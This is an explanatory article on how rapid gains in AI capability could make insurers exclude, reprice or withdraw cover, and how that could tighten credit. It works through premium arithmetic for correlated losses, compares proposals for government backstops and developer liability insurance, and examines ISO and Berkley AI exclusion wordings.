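# How sudden AI capability jumps could cause insurance and credit markets to retreat

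## How insurers price risk and why lenders rely on them

An insurer promises to pay for a stated kind of loss in return for a fixed sum paid in advance. A lender hands over money now in return for a promise of repayment with interest. Both depend on estimates of how often losses or defaults occur. An insurer that knows roughly how many warehouses burn down each year can charge every warehouse owner a small share of the total damage. A lender that knows how many small manufacturers fail to repay can set an interest rate that makes up for the unpaid loans. For familiar risks, the estimates come mostly from records of past losses, which actuaries (insurance statisticians) use to calculate how often losses happen and what they cost on average.

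Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) could make some of the loss records insurers use misleading within months. A capability jump here means a gain in what AI systems can do that is large and fast enough to make recent loss records a poor guide to future losses. A model that wins mathematics prizes but does not change losses from fire, fraud or theft would not count. If a jump occurs, insurers and lenders may offer less cover and credit, which would affect firms that need either, whether or not they use AI.

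Such a jump can make software flaws easier to find. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model and shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. These figures count repairs, so they do not show that losses from hacking rose. Losses may even have fallen, because defenders got the tool first. But an insurer that based its 2026 prices for hacking cover on 2025 claims was using data from a time when finding such flaws took scarce human skill.

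The value of a company can change just as abruptly. Suppose a bank has lent $50 million to a firm that sells software for drafting contracts, and judged the loan safe because the firm's customers have renewed their subscriptions for ten years. A new general-purpose AI model then does the same work for a fraction of the price. The firm starts to lose the revenue it needed to repay the loan, even though there has been no fire or lawsuit, and the bank can infer little from past renewals about whether customers will renew again.

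Rapid gains in AI capability matter to insurers because insurers learn slowly from claims. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI coding agents can finish without human help doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, while claims from that policy can take a year or more to affect new prices. Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that pricing is also difficult because there are few insured losses from AI agents to learn from, and many insured firms depend on the same few model providers and cloud services.

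### What a policy contains

The price of insurance is called the premium. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, defines it as money charged for coverage "reflecting expectation of loss". The part of the premium that equals the expected loss, before expenses and profit are added, is called the pure premium.

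A policy rarely pays for a whole loss. The retention, usually called the deductible in household policies, is the part the customer must pay before the insurer pays anything. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. If a firm with a $100,000 retention and a $1 million limit above it loses $1.5 million, the firm pays the first $100,000, the insurer pays the next $1 million, and the firm pays the last $400,000. A limit commonly applies to the total of all claims in a policy period, so a firm that uses up its limit in March has no cover left for a second loss in October.

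An exclusion is wording that removes a named kind of loss, such as loss from war, from a policy's cover. An endorsement is a clause that the insurer adds to a standard policy to widen or narrow the cover. Endorsements override the general contract, as NAIC notes, so a single one can remove cover that the standard wording grants. If a policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses by name, the insurer may still have to pay for them, which the industry calls silent AI cover. Affirmative AI cover names those losses as insured.

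Businesses generally hold several insurance policies. Property insurance pays for damage to the firm's own buildings and goods. General liability insurance pays when the firm injures other people or damages their property. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when the firm's advice or services cause a client financial loss. Cyber insurance covers data theft, ransom demands and network failures. Directors and officers insurance protects a company's leaders against claims of mismanagement. A single AI failure could lead to claims under more than one of these policies, or be covered by none of them.

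Insurers buy reinsurance to pass part of their own risk to another company, the reinsurer. The two may split premiums and losses in a fixed proportion, or the reinsurer may pay only the part of the insurer's losses above a set amount. Because a large reinsurer covers hurricanes in Florida, earthquakes in Japan and factory fires in Germany, it can absorb a disaster that would ruin a local company. Reinsurers also strongly influence what insurers sell, because when a reinsurer stops accepting some kind of loss, the insurer must either keep the entire risk or stop covering it too.

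Most business insurance policies run for a year. The insurer is ordinarily bound by the terms until renewal, when it can change the price or wording or decline to renew. A bank that has made a ten-year loan has no such yearly chance to change the terms or withdraw. If renewal dates are spread evenly through the year, an insurer that changes its mind today can apply the change to half of its customers within six months and to all of them within twelve.

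State law and policy wording affect how quickly insurers can retreat. Some US states have prior approval laws, which require the regulator to approve new rates and policy wordings before an insurer uses them. Liability policies also differ in which year's policy covers a mistake. Under what the NAIC calls a claims-made form, the insurer pays only if the harmful event and the claim both fall within the policy term, so an insurer that declines to renew may escape claims for errors that nobody has yet discovered. If a policy instead covers all harm that occurs during its term, whenever the claim arrives, the insurer remains liable for past years whatever it does at renewal.

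### Withdrawal, exclusion and repricing

An insurer that wants less exposure to a risk can retreat through withdrawal, exclusion or repricing. Withdrawal means it stops selling a type of policy, either entirely or to a class of customer. Exclusion means it renews the policy but no longer covers a named kind of loss. Repricing means it still covers the loss but charges a higher premium, or keeps the premium the same with a higher retention and a lower limit.

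Trout and colleagues expect that if an AI catastrophe happens before the industry is prepared, insurers will rush to add exclusions, and the remaining cover will be either unavailable or too expensive to buy. Such an event would be unprecedented, but the forecast relies on a common pattern that the trade calls a hard market. In a hard market, premiums rise, terms tighten, and insurers and reinsurers reduce their capacity, which is the total amount they are willing to put at risk on one kind of loss.

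Customers notice some forms of retreat more easily than others. A firm knows at once when its insurer withdraws, and it can look elsewhere. It also sees a price increase immediately and can weigh the new price against the risk. An exclusion is easier to miss because the firm still has a policy with the same title and perhaps the same premium. It may learn what the new endorsement removed only when it makes a claim. Repricing can also amount to withdrawal if the new price is so high that nobody buys the policy.

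### Why lenders want borrowers to be insured

A lender depends on the borrower's income and, in many loans, on collateral, which is property the lender may seize and sell if the borrower stops paying. An uninsured disaster can destroy both. Suppose a bank has lent $8 million against a factory worth $10 million, and the factory burns down. If the owner has fire insurance, the insurer pays to rebuild the factory or repay the bank. Without insurance, the owner loses the factory and its income, and the bank has a claim on a burnt site. Lenders also benefit when borrowers have liability insurance, because a large court judgment can bankrupt a borrower, and the lender may then have to compete with the injured parties for the remaining assets.

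Loan contracts therefore often require the borrower to maintain specified insurance. Some lenders buy the cover themselves if the borrower lets it lapse. NAIC describes this creditor-placed insurance as protection against losses that would impair the lender's interest or reduce the value of the collateral. Trout and colleagues observe that aviation financiers will not lease aircraft to airlines without adequate insurance.

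A borrower who has never missed a payment may therefore be in breach of its loan if insurers stop offering the cover the loan requires, and a new project that needs that cover may find no lender. Ordinary business insurance does not, however, pay a software firm for losing its customers to a better AI product, so the firm's lender bears that loss directly and can respond only through its lending terms.

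### The price of a thousand policies

To see why insurers might retreat from a risk whose average cost they know perfectly well, it helps to look at how they arrive at a price. The expected loss is the starting point: the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. An insurer that charged only this would break even over many average years, but it also has to survive the bad ones. It therefore holds capital, money from its shareholders that stands ready to pay claims when premiums fall short. The shareholders could have put that money elsewhere and want a return on it. So the rule is:

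premium = expected loss + (cost of capital × capital held against a bad year)

*Time-Consistent Actuarial Valuations* (2011) calls this the cost-of-capital principle and treats the second term as shareholders' compensation for providing the insurer's buffer. For a portfolio of many similar policies, *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits* (2013) calculates the capital for the whole portfolio and divides the charge among the policies. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance regulator, also multiplies a cost-of-capital rate by required capital to calculate the margin that insurers must add to their estimated liabilities.

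Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, the capital requirement reflects the loss an insurer would suffer over one year in a 1-in-200 event (Grochola and Schluetter, 2023). The insurer should therefore have enough capital to get through all but the worst 0.5% of years.

A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. Its capital costs 8% a year. The expected annual loss is $10,000 per policy, or $10 million for the portfolio. This example excludes expenses and taxes.

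Suppose first that the losses are independent, meaning one customer's loss doesn't affect the chance of another's. The number of losses then follows a binomial distribution, with an average of 10 a year and a standard deviation of about 3. In a 1-in-200 year there are 19 losses, which cost $19 million. Premiums already cover $10 million of that, so the insurer needs $9 million of capital. At 8%, that capital costs $720,000 a year, or $720 per policy, which brings the premium to about $10,700.

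If one event, such as the failure of an AI model that all 1,000 customers use, causes all the losses together, the premium is much higher, even though each policy still has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss and everything else is unchanged. Each year the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The expected loss is still $10 million, since 1% of $1 billion is the same as 1,000 times $10,000. But the 1-in-200 standard covers a 1-in-100 disaster, so the insurer must be able to pay the full $1 billion, which requires $990 million of capital beyond the $10 million in expected losses. Holding that capital costs $79.2 million a year and raises the premium to about $89,000 a policy, more than eight times as much as before.

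Correlated losses are losses that strike many policyholders at once from one cause. The table compares these two cases with two others. A larger independent portfolio costs less per policy than either, and a portfolio in which only some customers' losses share a cause falls between them.

| Portfolio | Losses in the 1-in-200 year | Capital needed | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 policies, all independent | about 127 | about $27 million | about $10,200 |
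| 1,000 policies, all independent | 19 | $9 million | about $10,700 |
| 1,000 policies, of which 100 share one cause | 109 | $99 million | about $17,900 |
| 1,000 policies, all sharing one cause | 1,000 | $990 million | about $89,000 |

When losses are independent, insurance gets cheaper as an insurer grows, because ten times as many policies need only about three times as much capital. When losses on all policies share one cause, growth does not lower the premium, because each new policy adds as much risk as the first. An insurer with only one such policy would also have to charge about $89,000, since it too must be ready to pay the full loss. Even when only a tenth of customers depend on the same cause, the average premium rises by two thirds.

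The example overstates the charge because it treats these policies as the insurer's whole business. An insurer that also covers storms and car accidents can back several unrelated risks with the same capital, which reduces the charge on each. Reinsurance spreads the risk further, as long as the reinsurer's other losses do not come from the same event. A storm damages a limited region, but a fault in a widely used AI model could affect customers on every continent on the same day. A reinsurer that had taken on AI risks from many countries could therefore face claims on all of them at once.

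The example also makes the formula look more reliable than it is, because the 1-in-200 standard excludes rarer events. If the common event had a 0.4% chance instead of 1%, the 1-in-200 year would contain no losses, the rule would require no capital and the premium would be only $4,000, even though the insurer would still face a $1 billion bill once in 250 years on average. Insurers therefore cannot rely on the formula alone for correlated risks. Zhu recommends detailed disaster scenarios and caps on how much risk an insurer may take on from any one model provider. Because the capital requirement jumps between 0.4% and 1%, a modest change in an insurer's estimate of a rare event's probability can change its price a lot.

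Actual premiums far exceed expected losses in markets where disasters strike many houses together. *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (2025) cites an estimate by Jung and Jung that the expected loss in US homeowners' insurance is typically only about 28% of the premium. In the worked example, the share is 93% when losses are independent and 11% when they all have the same cause. Expenses account for some of the gap in real policies, so the 28% figure does not isolate the effect of correlation, but it does show that customers will pay well above the expected loss for cover they need.

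Economists often assume that a buyer's dislike of risk follows the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally whether one is rich or poor. On that assumption, a firm worth $5 million would pay at most about $11,100 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. That is enough to cover the premium when risks are independent, but far below the $89,000 premium when they are correlated. Even a firm worth $1.1 million, which the loss would nearly ruin, would pay at most about $26,000. A loan contract that requires the cover might push a firm to pay more than this, but at $89,000 many would give up the loan or the project. Even if capital cost 4% instead of 8%, the correlated premium would still be nearly $50,000, more than either firm would willingly pay.

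Commercial AI has some of the features of the expensive case. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of business deployments rely on just three model providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI threats against formal tests of insurability and concludes that a premium covering the largest correlated loss from a provider's failure would exceed anything buyers would plausibly pay. Even with this concentration, one fault might not cause insured losses at thousands of firms, because firms use the same model for different tasks and with different safeguards. But where a common failure is likely enough to count in the bad year an insurer plans for, correlation alone can make cover unaffordable, even if the average loss has not risen and the insurer has estimated it correctly.

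## Three views of whether insurance for AI will fail

Correlated losses make AI cover unaffordable in a worked example, but people who study or sell insurance disagree about whether this will happen in practice and who should pay if it does. Some argue that private insurers cannot carry the largest AI losses, so governments should prepare a public backstop, a promise to pay, lend or reinsure when losses pass a set level. Others expect insurers to learn to sell AI cover, as they did with cover for hacking. A third group wants the companies that develop AI models to carry the risk before taxpayers do.

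The camps overlap. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon makes one of the main arguments for a backstop, while the law professor Gabriel Weil and the insurance researcher Cristian Trout want developers to pay first. Yet all three signed the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, which combines private insurance, a shared insurer for developers and government cover. Only Trout, the lead author, is responsible for every claim in the report.

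### Private insurers cannot carry the worst losses

Gregory Allen, a former senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for a backstop in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove they are insured, so for many firms, Allen argues, an activity that nobody will insure is "effectively prohibited". His example comes from 2012, when US and European sanctions cut off most tankers carrying Iranian crude oil from liability insurance, which nearly all major oil ports require. The tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted. Allen expects firms to hold back from using AI in much the same way if insurers stop covering AI losses in standard policies.

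The comparison with tankers fits best where someone checks for insurance before an activity goes ahead. Ports turned away uninsured tankers, but nobody inspects a retailer's policies before it installs a chatbot. An insurance exclusion for AI losses would stop a project only if a lender, customer or regulator demanded that cover, or if the firm's managers were unwilling to go ahead without it.

Allen's next premise is that AI does badly on a test insurers have used for decades. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a type of risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

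| Criterion | What insurers need | The Geneva Association's concern about generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic testing, insurers cannot easily tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss (fails) | Insurers can survive the worst event | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss amount (fails) | The typical claim is moderate and predictable | Single incidents can do great financial and reputational damage |
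| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | Data are scarce now, though enough losses should occur in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry (fails) | Customers know little that insurers do not | Insurers struggle to verify how firms manage AI |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers the risk and customers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes up prices, which smaller firms may be unable to pay |
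| Acceptable coverage limits | Limits are high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Consistency with public policy | Cover does not conflict with social norms | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | The law lets insurers define and cover the risk | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

In its summary of the report, the Geneva Association singles out the three failures: the largest possible loss is too big, average losses are too large, and customers know too much that insurers do not. Allen lists these correctly in the body of his paper, but his opening list of key judgments names loss frequency instead of average loss. This matters because the Association expects insurers to see enough AI losses in time. More claims would help less if their sizes varied enormously, as Allen argues they do. He compares the C$812 that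 a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada, the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But these losses have different causes, so an insurer could price fraud and copyright claims separately, as it does fire and theft.

The Geneva Association itself is more cautious than Allen. It calls its ratings subjective and "a basis for discussion", and it concludes that insurers can cover generative AI if they develop specialised products and better risk models. It also considers older AI, which does narrow tasks such as classification, relatively insurable.

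Allen thinks information asymmetry is the biggest problem. An insurer that cannot tell careful firms from careless ones has to charge them similar prices. Careful firms find the price too high and leave, the remaining customers cost more to insure, and the price goes up again. Economists call this adverse selection. Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, makes this worse if the insurer cannot check what its customers do. A capability jump can make checking harder. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, so underwriters, the insurance staff who assess and price risks, could not examine it properly. Allen cites analysts at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, who concluded that insurers must "price uncertainty rather than risk".

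Better information would not remove correlated losses. Kalinich told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". This is the most expensive case in the earlier table, in which all the losses share one cause.

Swiss Re's research institute makes a broader claim about cyber risk in a September 2026 study with the London School of Economics. In *Swiss Re*, a trade news article on the study, Hinton (2026) quotes its conclusion that pandemics, "extreme cyber accumulation" and wider infrastructure failures "by definition exceed the private-sector risk-bearing capacity". Insurers use "cyber accumulation" to mean correlated losses from cyber events. The researchers observe that three firms controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, so a single outage could bring claims from unrelated customers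 under several types of policy. They define the extreme case as one that private capital cannot carry, but do not measure how large a loss that would take. Their main data are the risks that 91 large US companies named in annual filings, which show what companies worry about but not how much insurers could pay.

Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exhausting them, and larger ones to need government money. They also estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. That estimate includes the effects of stalled AI adoption, a regulatory backlash and investors pulling out, as well as the sudden withdrawal of insurance, so it does not isolate the harm from insurers retreating.

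Allen concludes that Congress should prepare a backstop now but introduce it in stages, with private and industry money covering losses first. He argues that if the market doesn't need help, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. The government would have no claims to pay in that case, but the promise of public money could still do harm before any disaster if it led developers to take less care or insurers to charge too little.

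Allen also wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against safety standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, funded his paper, as he discloses, and employs one of Trout's co-authors. Fathom promotes verification as the remedy for information asymmetry, so its funding is a reason to look harder at Allen's claim that information asymmetry is the most basic failure.

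Some supporters of a government backstop still want insurers to take on much more risk. Mike McGavick, a former head of the insurer XL Group, told actuaries in June 2026 that insurers should move towards cyber and AI risk and find parts they can cover, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026). He expects outside investors to supply capital for any part that insurers can model well, as they already do for natural disasters. But he thinks cyber insurance needs a government backstop because the industry's balance sheet is too small for the worst losses.

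### Insurers will learn to sell the cover

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), two American scholars of insurance law, predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that silent AI cover under several kinds of liability policy already protects many firms, and that insurers have begun to sell small amounts of affirmative AI cover. Cyber insurance started that way, they argue, and is now a $16.6 billion business in the US. They expect AI cover to grow similarly, because insurers have met the demand for cover against new forms of liability before.

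Abraham and Sharkey also advise courts and insurers not to treat AI as a single risk. If a warehouse robot injures a worker, the insurer faces a familiar kind of bodily injury claim, and it can decide how to handle such claims separately from copyright or defamation. Insurers might then refuse to cover one category of AI loss and continue to cover the rest. Their point is also a good objection to the Geneva Association's rating of generative AI as a whole, since a tool that summarises meetings and one that diagnoses patients could get very different ratings.

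Abraham and Sharkey's forecast depends on timing, however. Silent cover lasts only until insurers exclude AI at renewal, and many US insurers have sought permission to do so. If exclusions spread before affirmative cover grows, firms could go years without cover for AI. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. Abraham and Sharkey also write about liability in general, and growth in ordinary liability cover would not show that insurers could pay 10,000 claims at once. Insurers might serve most customers well and still exclude the worst case. Both the forecast and the argument for a backstop would then be right.

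Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer and reinsurer Everest Group, is also optimistic about the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks. Carrier Management (2026) reported that at a conference in June 2026 he accused the media of exaggerating the danger from Mythos and said that insurers are in "the same arms race we were before AI". He said the alarming demonstrations involved companies that had no defences and took no action, whereas Everest's clients use excellent security tools, which AI is improving. He argued that criminals can exploit what others develop but lack the means to build a model like Mythos. Williamson expects fraudulent emails to become a little easier to write, but he considers an AI-assisted attack that brings down a cloud service such as Microsoft's Azure extremely unlikely.

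Mozilla's early use of Mythos supports part of this. But defenders keep their lead only while developers restrict access to their strongest models, and Anthropic warned in April that similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. Williamson himself called the situation "very fluid". He was also talking about criminals, whom better security can stop. Kalinich fears a faulty model that thousands of firms deliberately use in their normal work, which security tools may do nothing to prevent.

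Insurers also have a commercial reason to adapt. Williamson compares building data centres and power lines for AI to building American railways in the 19th century, and says Everest is "leaning into" the demand for cover. In a Geneva Association survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to generative AI, and more than two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. The survey does not show that they would pay anything close to the eightfold increase in the earlier example of fully correlated losses.

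### Developers should pay before taxpayers do

Weil and Trout care less about whether insurance exists than about who would pay for an AI disaster, because whoever would pay has a reason to prevent it. A lawsuit cannot recover more than a company owns, and lawyers call a company that cannot pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that a developer already facing bankruptcy has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

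Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend $30 million a year on a precaution that would remove the danger, even though the precaution would spare the public $100 million a year in expected harm.

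Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives further reasons why developers take too little care. They are racing for a market in which the winner may take most of the profit. Each pays the full cost of its own safety research, while its competitors share the benefits. An accident like Three Mile Island's nuclear accident would hurt the whole industry, so each developer would rather the others paid to prevent it. The developer most willing to race ahead is also probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout, who now works for an AI insurer but did this research before joining it, thinks insurance can correct some of these incentives. Fireproofing one house also makes the neighbours' houses safer, and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from all of it. An insurer that covered every leading AI developer would have the same reason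 to pay for safety research.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would inspect the developer, set conditions and charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, since it would have to pay the claims if it misjudged the risk. If the developer in the example had to carry $50 billion of cover, the insurer would expect to pay out an average of $50 million a year and would have to charge at least that much. If the insurer dropped that charge for a developer that took the $30 million precaution, the developer would save more than the precaution cost. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adds that compulsory insurance prevents adverse selection, because careful developers cannot leave the pool.

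Weil also proposes a way for insurers to keep up with AI progress. They would reassess a developer whenever it began a major training run, released a model for anyone to download and run, or produced one with abilities beyond those they had evaluated. Insurers could then adjust prices after a capability jump without waiting for claims. The scheme depends on legal liability, since a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) criticised a California policy report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause.

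Weil accepts that no insurer could pay for the largest catastrophes. He notes that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that an AI disaster could cost as much or more. A loss that size would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer, so the insurer's premiums would not reflect the danger. Weil would therefore limit compulsory insurance to losses that private capital can pay. For larger losses, he suggests that all the leading developers share the cost, with public money available above that.

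In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he also argues that courts should add punitive damages to compensation when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe. In the example, the developer escapes paying for $90 billion of the $100 billion in harm, which averages $90 million a year. If near misses happened once a century, an extra $9 billion penalty for each would restore the missing incentive, and the developer could still pay it. But a court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that did not happen, the same estimate that insurers find hard to make.

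Weil treats an insurer's refusal of cover as a useful warning. Allen sees a brake on a valuable technology, but Weil writes that if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium, "that is the system working". The strength of this argument is that an insurer has its own money at stake. If it studies a model and declines to cover it, outsiders learn something they could not learn from the developer's assurances.

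But the price of cover depends on how much capital the insurer must hold, as well as on the danger. If the insurer in the example had to hold the full $50 billion at 8% a year, the capital would cost about $4 billion annually, or 80 times the expected claims. A developer could fail to find cover because the possible loss was so large, even if its model did far more good than harm. A refusal is better evidence of danger when insurers turn down one developer and cover its rivals.

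Trout is also warier than Weil of letting missing insurance stop AI development. His longer study, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), calls a complete halt for that reason "a pyrrhic victory". He would require only the few leading developers to carry insurance, and only against specific catastrophes. Ideally, they would form a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, under threat of a compulsory pool run by insurers if they did not. His earlier proposal, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), is closer to Allen's. The government would insure developers directly and charge each one a compulsory fee that rose with its risk, as estimated by surveyed experts. Taxpayers would still be liable for the worst losses, but developers would pay for that protection in advance.

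Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, also backs insurance for developers. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* ran his views under a headline about forcing AI firms to buy "nuclear-style insurance". In his own, milder post, he called liability insurance for developers "an option worth considering" (Bengio, 2025). Allen replies that the American nuclear scheme covers only about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, while tens of thousands of firms use AI models. That is a serious difficulty for any scheme that covers all those firms, but it matters less for a rule aimed at developers, who are few and easy to identify.

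Mark Geistfeld, who studies accident law, warns against making liability too broad. In the abstract in The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, he points out that many injured people already have health insurance. If AI companies must also compensate them regardless of fault, the public pays for the same injury twice, through health insurance premiums and higher product prices. People could be worse off unless the stricter rule prevented enough injuries to make up for this. The objection applies mainly to everyday accidents and is weaker against Trout's narrow requirement for catastrophes.

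### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Allen believes cover is already shrinking, while Abraham and Sharkey expect existing policies to keep paying and new ones to appear. Counting exclusions cannot settle this, because an insurer may get permission for an exclusion and never use it, or sell back the same cover in a separate policy.

Even if cover is shrinking, capability jumps may not be the cause. Insurers could be reacting to lawsuits, or raising all their prices after a bad year. If the jumps are responsible, terms should change soon after major advances, especially in the types of insurance those advances affect. Williamson's account of the arms race implies that cyber insurance, at least, should change little.

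Predictions about whether markets will recover unaided rest partly on history. Abraham and Sharkey draw confidence that they will from the growth of cyber insurance. Trout fears a repeat of what followed the September 11, 2001 attacks, when insurers abruptly limited or stopped selling terrorism cover and the US government intervened.

Trout also warns that a sudden exclusion of AI risks could freeze economic activity, because bank loans often require insurance. An exclusion would reduce lending this way only if lenders required cover for AI losses in particular. Lenders might also retreat regardless of what insurers did, as in the earlier example of the contract-software firm.

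How a government backstop affects a developer's care depends largely on the size of loss at which it starts to pay. A judgment-proof developer already has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for, so a backstop that starts above that level might change its behaviour only slightly. A backstop that starts lower would pay for losses that the developer or its insurer would otherwise have good reason to prevent.

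## What insurers have excluded and what they still cover

By December 2026, US insurers had won permission to exclude AI losses from many kinds of business policy. There is much less evidence of how often they have added those exclusions to customers' policies, so it is unclear whether cover is shrinking, as Allen believes.

### How an exclusion reaches a policy

Most US insurers write their business policies using standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings* that ISO forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, a category that includes most insurance other than life and health.

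In July 2025, ISO published exclusions for generative AI, which creates text, images or other content. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), insurers began filing the exclusions with state regulators a month later and could attach them to policies from January 2026. An insurer files the form in each state where it wants to use it. States with prior approval laws require the regulator's consent first, while other states may let the insurer start sooner.

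Approval of ISO's exclusions doesn't by itself change any policy, because insurers can choose whether to use them. An insurer can add them to every policy, only to policies for certain trades, or to none. Insurers decide at renewal, and the law firm Haynes Boone reminds policyholders that an AI exclusion may be negotiable like any other term.

If renewals are spread evenly through the year, an insurer could have added an exclusion that became available on January 1 to more than 90% of its annual policies by early December. For an exclusion that became available on July 1, the share could have reached about 43%.

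Surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that ordinary ("admitted") insurers decline, can generally use their own policy wording, including exclusions, without state approval. Some were already excluding AI before ISO's forms took effect, according to the Big I, an insurance agents' association, in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

### One lawsuit under two wordings

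ISO's broadest general liability exclusion for generative AI, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" the technology. Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. A narrower form, CG 40 48, excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and finished work. The forms define generative AI as a learning system "trained on data" that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code, according to Big I.

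The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a wider exclusion for its directors and officers, professional liability and fiduciary policies (the last kind protects people who manage employee benefit plans). It excludes any claim based on, arising from or attributable to the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. It also applies if a firm fails to detect AI content that somebody else made, if its chatbot makes a promise to a customer, or if its managers mislead investors about AI. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth in National Law Review, includes the full text.

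Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system, generative or not, that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. It would probably include a bank's credit-scoring model, which does not obviously fit ISO's definition.

Suppose a contractor builds a storage platform in a warehouse. The platform collapses and injures a worker, who sues for $2 million. The table shows how each wording would apply to four versions of the lawsuit if it were in the contractor's general liability policy. This is a realistic test of Berkley's wording because Leung and colleagues list a separate Berkley filing that excludes AI just as broadly from general liability.

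| The lawsuit and the facts | ISO's CG 40 47 | Berkley's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Workers fitted the wrong bolts. The complaint mentions in passing that a chatbot wrote the contractor's bid. | The insurer probably pays, since the chatbot did not contribute to the injury | The insurer may refuse, but the contractor can argue that the claim is not attributable to AI |
| The complaint alleges that a chatbot chose the wrong bolts. In fact an engineer chose them. | The insurer probably pays any damages but may dispute the defence costs | The insurer has strong grounds to refuse, because alleged use is enough |
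| A chatbot did choose the wrong bolts, and workers fitted them as instructed. | The insurer probably refuses | The insurer probably refuses |
| A program that predicts loads, but creates no content, led to the wrong choice. | The insurer probably pays | The insurer probably refuses |

A standard general liability policy also pays for the customer's legal defence, and courts in many states decide whether the insurer owes that defence by looking at what the complaint alleges. Under Berkley's wording, a contractor falsely accused of using AI for a design could therefore win its case and still have to pay its own legal bill.

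Allen writes in his CSIS paper that an insurer can invoke Berkley's exclusion if a plaintiff asserts AI involvement, however weakly. An insurer could try this, but the word "alleged" only removes the need to prove that somebody used AI. The claim must still be based on that use, arise from it or be attributable to it, and a passing mention of AI does not obviously meet that test. The Hunton lawyers also expect some insurers to check only whether a claim refers to AI, but they consider the exclusion's reach "far less certain" than its title suggests.

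Haynes Boone quotes a different exclusion from an actual policy that comes closer to Allen's description. It excludes claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the customer. The contractor in the first version of the lawsuit would have a weaker argument against this wording.

ISO's form is also broad. If a contractor uses AI for a single estimate that contributes to an accident, the exclusion could apply to the whole claim, Rosanes reports. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that it may also apply when a supplier or consultant used the AI. In *Arising Out of AI?* (Insurance Journal, December 2026), Lyons (2026) expects the new exclusions to bring a new generation of disputes over their scope.

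### What the counts of filings measure

According to Allen's CSIS paper, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. The paper presents both figures as evidence that insurers are retreating. Its text gives no source for the first figure and credits the second to an April 23, 2026 report in The Information, a technology news site.

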